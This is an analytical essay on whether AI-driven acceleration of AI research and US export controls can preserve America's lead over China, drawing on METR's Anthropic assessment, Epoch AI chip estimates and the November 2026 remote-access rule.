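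Leaks change the result much more. If the follower gets each of the leader's methods six months late, its methods stay six months behind however fast the leader moves. In year 4, that delay gives the leader an advantage of 7.6 to 1 with substitutes, but only 1.13 to 1 with complements. Self-sustaining acceleration increases the advantage from a lead of a given number of months, but the lead itself grows longer only if the leader also keeps its methods secret.

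Extra chips may not speed up the leader's research. Whitfill and Wu consider the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the models they are meant to improve. In that case, a lab that has ten times its rival's research compute, and also trains models with ten times the compute, can run no more of these experiments than the rival. It has better models, but its methods improve no faster. How far this applies depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models.

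### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu studied spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that can easily swap one for the other should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and the labs did. For every 1 per cent that labour became more expensive relative to compute, they used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. Any figure above 1 means the two are substitutes.

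But the labs' models were growing too. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they found that the price of one experiment had risen faster than wages, yet labs had spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimate fell to about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data don't show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one lab for one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't matter, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the years.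 Their higher estimate dropped from 2.6 to 0.9, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently. Whitfill and Wu have since joined Cunningham's paper as co-authors, and it calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, a thousand times the research labour gives 25 times the speed, which lies between two extremes. If labour and compute start out equally important, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by about 330 under Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, but would not increase it at all if the two were perfect complements. Spending is another rough guide to labour's importance, because a sensible lab spends more on the inputs that help it most. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about a third of the cost of training frontier models went on researchers' salaries. If labour's importance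 stayed at a third, a thousandfold increase would multiply research effort by ten. So 25 is a reasonable middle figure, but it comes from a model rather than a measurement.

By the same rule, a lab with ten times its rival's compute and the same number of human researchers has about 4.6 times the research effort. If AIs did all the work, the chips would supply both the labour and the experiments, so the lab would have ten times the research effort, whether or not labour and experiments can replace each other. Automation therefore makes a compute lead more valuable for research, even if progress never becomes self-sustaining.

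### Loops that survive leaks

Better methods are one of several things that can feed back into AI research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study how such feedback loops combine, in work that includes *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. One is the revenue loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues use their framework to show that the strengths of the loops add up. If a combined strength of 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, a software loop of 0.6 and a revenue loop of 0.5 would each die out alone but would sustain acceleration together, because they add up to 1.1.

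The revenue loop is slower, since a lab can change its code in a day but needs months or years to build a data centre. It matters to a rivalry because a follower who copies a leaked method doesn't also get the leader's customers, so leaks weaken this loop less.

Alternatively, the same discovery may help a lab more if it has more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements in pre-training methods helped more at larger scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of those results, methods became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small training runs but 2.5 times as efficient at frontier scale. For pre-training, this contradicts the assumption in most models of AI progress that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount.

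Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the idea with an extreme case, in which a model's ability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, that same compute and the quality of its methods. If a leader has 10 units of compute, a follower has 1, and both use methods of quality 10, the leader's ability is 10 × 10 = 100 and the follower's is 1 × 1 = 1. A 10 to 1 lead in compute becomes a 100 to 1 lead in ability, even though the leader keeps no methods secret.

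The real effect on the gap with China is surely far smaller, because the best Chinese labs train at scales much closer to the frontier than to the small runs in that comparison. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and they might look for other kinds of methods if compute stopped growing. The finding also counts against the expectation that software alone will keep accelerating. In the extreme case, once there is too little compute to take advantage of better algorithms, improving them further achieves nothing.

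### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, research effort and the efficiency of methods each roughly tripled every year, so efficiency doubled each time effort did. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

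The observed gain is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with AI after Anthropic's models had gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably smaller. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on how fast methods improve. The same paper also lists an estimate that methods become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only tripled, the required gain would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent per point, and 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster than that too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

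In a note published by the evaluation group METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also list reasons it could end early, including shortages of data or chips and the possibility that AI may be good at improving only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Similarly, software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. A short acceleration would put the leader ahead for a while, but the follower could catch up once its own AI was good enough to make the same improvements.

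### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR is a non-profit that takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access to their models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute and staff, and drew on about 15 interviews.

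METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

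METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, rather than twice as fast. AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers, and METR saw only early signs that it would soon make important contributions on its own.

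Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His explanation suggests Anthropic thinks rivals could copy at least some of what made it faster.

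Infobae also lists METR's doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

Surveys of staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low. Measures of output are a little more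 informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that because Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

AI speeds up individual work much more than it speeds up progress across the field. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. METR's later figure is higher, partly because it includes newer, stronger models.

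Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of model on three measures of ability, but found no acceleration on a fourth. That change began in 2024, so it can't easily explain a new speed-up since October 2025. But it shows that a new way of training can double the pace without AI doing the research. METR itself thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

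Even if AI caused the whole doubling, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* distinguishes mathematically between fast progress and self-amplifying progress. A productive lab can move fast even if each improvement contributes less to the next. A lab can also enter the self-amplifying state before anyone notices an acceleration. The test is whether Anthropic would continue to speed up if it stopped adding staff and chips, but it is still adding both, so the test hasn't been run.

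Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood against the policy. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's own thresholds for automated and accelerated AI research as not reached. The two companies' thresholds may not be equivalent, but a speed-up at one American lab evidently does not prove the same speed-up at another.

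### Research without human direction

Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that real research is often less well defined, so doing well on such tasks is weak evidence that AI can replace researchers.

To test this, in July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier AI agents the central questions of two good papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

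Two papers are too few to show how often AI would fail. The results are also compatible with METR's findings, because an assistant that does all the engineering can make a good researcher much faster even if it has poor judgement about what to try. AI judgement seems to be improving on the research decisions where it has been measured against human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

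As long as research needs human judgement, a lab can't turn chips directly into research labour, and skilled people remain valuable. The full ten-to-one advantage in research effort would come only when AI could also make those judgements. Until then, China's researchers can make up for some of the country's shortage of chips.

### What happens to the gap?

All of these measurements come from American labs and models. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. If Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress in one year, its lead over a Chinese lab that still made one year's worth and learned nothing from American work would grow by 12 months every year. Comparisons of released models don't show the lead growing nearly that fast.

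Public models may show only part of the acceleration. Thezvi points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its pace hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic reported a 1.7-times speed-up in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR later got a higher figure because it had data on newer internal models.

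The main reason to expect a smaller effect is that followers can use the leader's models too. A Chinese developer that gets access to Claude, openly or through a disguised account, has an AI research assistant that runs on American chips, which leaves more of its own chips free for experiments. Something similar may already be happening among American labs. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's best public models might be better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, outsiders who use Anthropic's models could gain more from AI than OpenAI's staff do.

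As an invented example, suppose the leader's best internal model makes research twice as fast and its best released model makes it 1.7 times as fast. In a year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months without AI. A follower without AI makes 12 months' worth. A follower using the released model makes just over 20 months' worth and needs about two more months to reach 24. Access to the released model therefore removes most of the leader's advantage, although the leader still has the better model.

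Leaders can respond by keeping their best models in-house. METR found that unreleased models caused the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Three of them had finished training between July and October. At OpenAI, a typical researcher's spending on AI rose from around $150 a day in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that during this period staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it to themselves for about six weeks at most, because it was already out when Willison wrote on 6 September.

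A six-week head start adds little to a lead. Gould and Bostock assumed, when they modelled waiting periods, that a lab's previous model is only slightly worse than its newest. If so, a follower who has the previous model is only slightly slower. To extend their lead much, labs would have to hold back several generations of models or make released models much less useful for AI research. Anthropic has started to do the latter by limiting Claude's help with building the systems that train frontier models.

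Access to the leader's models helps a follower most if AI researchers can replace experiments with thinking. The leader's research loop is also strongest in that case. If experiments are the bottleneck, access to the leader's AI researchers does little for a lab without chips, but the leader's own progress is also limited by how many chips it has. So the research loop could produce a large and growing lead only if AI researchers were very productive and the leader kept its rivals from using them.

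Withholding a model also costs a lab revenue if it has several close American competitors, because customers would move to whichever of them released a comparable model first. Labs would have more reason to withhold a model if it became worth more to them for doing research than as a product. The lead could then widen for some time before anyone outside the labs could measure it.

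## Whether export controls can preserve the lead for long enough

Every argument for a compute lead depends on the lead lasting. Export controls can preserve it only if Chinese developers can't get the same computing power some other way. Their four main sources are chips made in China, chips imported with American permission, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

### Where Chinese compute comes from

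| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents | In use in late 2026 |
| Made by Huawei | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Produced in 2026 |
| Smuggled | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Total through 2025 |
| Legal imports of the H20 | 220,000 H100-equivalents | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Newer chips with American licences | Nearly 900,000 chips, delivery uncertain | Approved December 2025 to May 2026 |

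The figures cover different periods, so they don't add up to a total, but each source is large enough to matter.

Rented compute was growing fastest. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that it would rise from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The rented share of all Chinese compute would then rise from 22 to 32 per cent, based on IFP's projections. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that a fifth of Chinese compute is rented. The share is a third for compute that can train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese ones. That third is 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

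If all the approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, licensed imports would have supplied about as much compute as Huawei's entire production for 2026. But Beijing held up a shipment of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, and Nvidia has stopped sending more.

Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first started with indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025, about half of them in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI discounted this total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate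 has a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two results are fairly close, but nobody knows how much smuggling escapes notice. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs records provide some separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

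Smugglers can also make up for lost legal sales. While Washington blocked H20 sales to China between April and July 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips there, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 imports had averaged about the same amount per quarter, assuming they were spread evenly over the five quarters before the ban. So smuggling during those months may have supplied as much arithmetic capacity as the lost sales would have. But some of that smuggling would have happened without the ban, and H100-equivalents understate the H20's value for inference.

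### Does China replace a chip it can't buy?

When Nvidia can't sell a chip to a Chinese company, the company may order one from Huawei instead. That adds to China's compute only if Huawei can make another chip, which at present it mostly can't. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and an analyst at Maybank told The Straits Times that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

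Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so the gap in compute is much larger. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. IFP's estimate, which Feith cites in work published by the Hudson Institute, is lower, at 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, so including the other Chinese chipmakers would raise either percentage by about a quarter.

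One limit is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older equipment. It still fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. China has partly built its own extreme ultraviolet prototypes, but they are most likely far from reliable, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

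SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. A large chip is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, and the yield, or share of chips that work, falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 per cent. With the same density of defects, a chip of area A has this yield:

yield = 0.7^(A ÷ 137)

In the example, only 12 per cent of chips would work at 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size a factory can print. The low yield of large chips is probably why Huawei built its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, down from two of about 665 in the older 910C. The smaller size raises the yield in the example from 18 to 35 per cent, but leaves less room for circuits on each piece.

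For now, memory limits Huawei most. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year use Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, and about a third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.

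If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI divides the gap into two parts:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's Chinese HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Nvidia's compute per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's | 2.7 | 9 |
| Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's | about 200 | about 100 |

China's memory makers are catching up quickly, but improvements in Nvidia's chips cancel much of the gain. Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either, because even smuggling in ten times Huawei's whole domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory would raise its 2028 output to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

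These comparisons use peak arithmetic speed, and Huawei does somewhat better on other measures. With Chinese HBM alone, it would ship about 3 per cent as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2028. It is also good at connecting thousands of weak chips into one system. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

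Refusing a sale can also add to America's stock of chips, because American companies are short of them too. Dean Ball makes this point in Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion*. Suppose America has 100 units of compute, China has 10, and Nvidia has two more to sell. The American lead falls to 8.3 to 1 if China gets them and rises to 10.2 to 1 if an American company does.

A 2026 Asia Society commentary adds another argument against selling. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips at home, Huawei can export more of its own. Sales meant to keep the world using American technology could then help Huawei win customers abroad.

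### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The controls may lead Huawei to make more chips in ten years, even if it can't make more this year. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* argues that the controls have accelerated Chinese investment and helped Chinese companies build their own ecosystem. The commentary against selling disagrees. Like Anthropic, it points out that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls, dating it to 2014, and it says the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse hardware at a critical time. But the controls could still have made that drive more urgent.

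Market shares are consistent with a speed-up but don't prove one, because a company's share goes up when its main competitor leaves, even if it makes no more chips than before. Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an estimate from Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that Chinese chips would take nearly 90 per cent of the high-end market in 2026.

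Huawei's production is better evidence. It is expected to nearly double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. But many of those chips contain foreign parts. In 2024 Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC, and a teardown of its 910C chip found South Korean memory. So some of the growth comes from getting around the controls, which Huawei can't count on doing again.

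Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment have opposite effects on Huawei. Chip controls give it customers, revenue and advice from the engineers who use its chips. Epoch AI thinks that advice could help Huawei improve its software, much as leading AI labs helped Nvidia. But equipment controls keep Huawei from making enough chips to take full advantage of the demand. Equipment and memory now limit production, so the controls have probably held China back overall. That could change if China learns to make both, and by then Huawei would have had years without much foreign competition.

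The worst combination for the United States would be to ban chip exports but allow exports of chipmaking equipment. Supporters of the Match Act want to prevent that.

Older American controls give the critics some support. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* describes restrictions on encryption software that lasted until 1999, when foreign companies were displacing American ones. In the early 2000s Washington also tried to limit Chinese access to powerful processors, and CSIS believes this encouraged China to work harder on its own. CEPA's *H200 a Perspective on Export Control Failures* adds that buyers got around the limits of the 1990s by combining many weaker chips.

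AI chips are easier to control than encryption, because nobody can copy a chip the way they copy software and no other country sells an equally good alternative. Combining weaker chips is still an option, and Huawei does it, but this takes many more chips, and China is short of them.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

During the industrial revolution, Britain's Parliament banned the export of textile machinery and designs and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used the Board of Trade's records to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament abandoned what remained of it in 1843.

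Ball tells the story as a warning. Samuel Slater learned the trade as an apprentice in England, then set up a textile business in America with New England investors. Francis Cabot Lowell got into British factories, memorised the machines and built his own version at home. By Ball's account, within a few decades America was producing at least as much cloth as Britain and selling machinery to countries that couldn't easily buy the better British kind. Some British industrialists had objected that the ban would shrink their market and encourage other countries to develop their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Huang makes almost the same argument about Huawei.

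The comparison with Britain has limits. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research, stresses how weak the British authorities were. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against getting caught. Today many foreign companies take extra care to obey American rules because they fear the penalties. The technology of the Industrial Revolution was also much simpler. Chipmaking equipment contains thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from several countries, so nobody could copy it from memory as Lowell copied a loom.

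The British case is better evidence that controls leak than that they backfire. If foreign buyers could get smuggled machines so easily, the ban can't have given them much reason to build their own. Ball says America took a few decades to catch up, while supporters of chip controls need a delay of only a few years if they are right about when AI will matter most.

Ball doesn't conclude that America should sell its chips. He doubts that Britain could have chosen differently, since textiles were so important to its economy and power, and he thinks the same is true of America and AI. He also argues that relaxing the controls now wouldn't persuade China to give up on making its own chips.

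### The first effects of the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule is a test of whether Washington can close a major route to American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's supply of large-cluster compute by a bit more than a month as of the end of 2028. If this rate holds throughout, stopping half of the rentals would delay that supply by five or six months, and stopping all of them by nearly a year.

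A ten-month delay in compute would set Chinese models back by less than ten months, because better methods are also making every chip more useful. IFP expected China's compute to nearly double in a year. At that pace, the delay would leave China with about 40 per cent less compute than it would otherwise have had. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, that shortfall equals about two and a half months of model progress.

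Companies reacted before the government had enforced the rule. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training schedules for the company's next models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that would have served ByteDance from Malaysia. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times.

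Moonshot seems especially vulnerable because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A person who knows its operations estimated that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to about the middle of 2027, and said China didn't have enough spare computing power to make up the loss. Moonshot is now looking for chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs.

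Z.AI had hoped to finish its delayed GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could push that into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters as the planned GLM-5.5. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

These reports describe plans and expectations, mostly from anonymous sources, and some of the delay comes from American defences against distillation. But they suggest that the companies can't easily replace rented chips. The Maybank analyst expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centres at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from those competitors. The rule could do more damage to China's best models than the share of compute it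 affects would suggest, because small companies have built many of them.

The effect could still fade if the government doesn't enforce the rule. About 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese customers is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, which should make inspection easier. But the exemption for recommendation software could cover much of what happens there. DayOne, which runs the two largest of these sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that has a leading short-video platform and that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exemption could create a very large loophole.

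Intermediaries are another weakness. Federal authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. BIS will decide licence applications case by case and hasn't said what criteria it will use. It expects only about a hundred more applications a year, but it has become much slower at processing applications. In 2025 the AI Futures Project complained that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, and thought a few hundred million dollars more could decide the AI race.

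Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen at first, but thinks China could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he saw the restrictions as a window in which China could grow on its own.

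### When would refusal start to help China?

If refusing to sell chips to China reduces its compute now but leads it to build a bigger chip industry later, the right policy depends on which years matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that American sales would add 3 units to China's compute every year from 2027. If America refuses to sell, Chinese factories would produce 1 extra unit in 2029, 2 in 2030, 3 in 2031 and so on. Suppose also that none of these chips wear out.

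| End of year | Total from American sales | Extra Chinese production after refusal | Effect of refusal on China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 2028 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 2030 | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| 2032 | 18 | 10 | −8 |
| 2034 | 24 | 21 | −3 |
| 2035 | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| 2037 | 33 | 45 | +12 |

Refusing to sell chips to China leaves it with less compute until 2035 and more from then on. China's extra yearly production exceeds the lost sales by 2032, but making up for what it missed earlier takes another three years. America should therefore refuse if AI matters most around 2030, but refusal would leave China better off if AI matters most around 2040.

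The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Largest shortfall | Refusal leaves China ahead by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2035 |
| Extra Chinese production is twice as large | 7 | 2032 |
| China gets half of the refused compute by smuggling or renting | 3.5 | 2032 |
| Extra Chinese production is half as large | 13.5 | 2041 |
| Extra Chinese production starts in 2032 | 18 | 2040 |
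| Chips last only five years | 9 | 2034 |

Leaky controls are the worst option for America. If half of the refused compute gets through, China's largest shortfall is less than two fifths of what it would otherwise be, but its chip industry still grows just as much. In reality, a steady supply of smuggled chips might also weaken the incentive to build factories. Controls on equipment and memory are supposed to delay China's extra production. A three-year delay doubles the largest shortfall and gives America five more years.

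If each unit in the example is a million H100-equivalents, sales of 3 million a year are more than the January 2026 rule would have allowed at first. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put that limit at up to 2 million H200s. The example also assumes a large response from Chinese factories. Refusing to sell chips would by itself have to add a million H100-equivalents to their output in 2029, roughly as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory in all of 2028. The later increases are more plausible, because Epoch AI's optimistic scenario has Huawei making 12 million or more in 2030.

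The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives dates in the same range. It estimates that China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement is mediocre, and that strong enforcement that also covers equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. The period it considers crucial, 2027 and 2028, comes before refusal would start to help China in any version of the example. Even if that period came three years later, refusal would still have left China with less compute.

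Those forecasts date from 2025, and "significant numbers" doesn't mean as many as Nvidia makes. Epoch AI's more recent work suggests that China will probably still be far behind in 2030. But in its optimistic scenario, China would add two and a half to four times as much compute in 2030 alone as IFP thinks the country had in total at the end of 2026. That could be enough for many dangerous uses, even if America had much more.

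The case for selling becomes stronger if the crucial years come late. A chip sold in 2027 may be nearly worthless by 2035, while a factory that China built because it couldn't buy the chip could still be running. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the late 2030s might therefore favor selling chips now and stopping shortly before then. This would work only if America knew when to stop and China neglected its own chip industry until that point.

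Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a compromise if the American government has decided to sell chips to China. The government would sell chips no better than the best ones China can make in quantity, and limit their number so that America kept eight or nine times as much compute as China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter minimum of ten times as much. Either rule would adjust to Chinese progress automatically, because America could sell more only as its own stock grew.

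The ratio is hard to measure. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000. ChinaTalk gives a wide range for China's total compute. If its central figure implied a lead of 10 to 1, the true lead could be anywhere between about 6 to 1 and 16 to 1. A government using the rule could easily block sales it meant to allow, or allow far more than it intended.

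How much refusal would expand China's industry matters even more than the exact ratio. In the example, China builds no extra factories if America sells. But Beijing's limits on H200 purchases suggest that it wants those factories whether or not America sells. If China would build most of them anyway, refusal adds little to its later production and takes longer to start helping China. If China would build all of them anyway, selling chips only adds to its compute.
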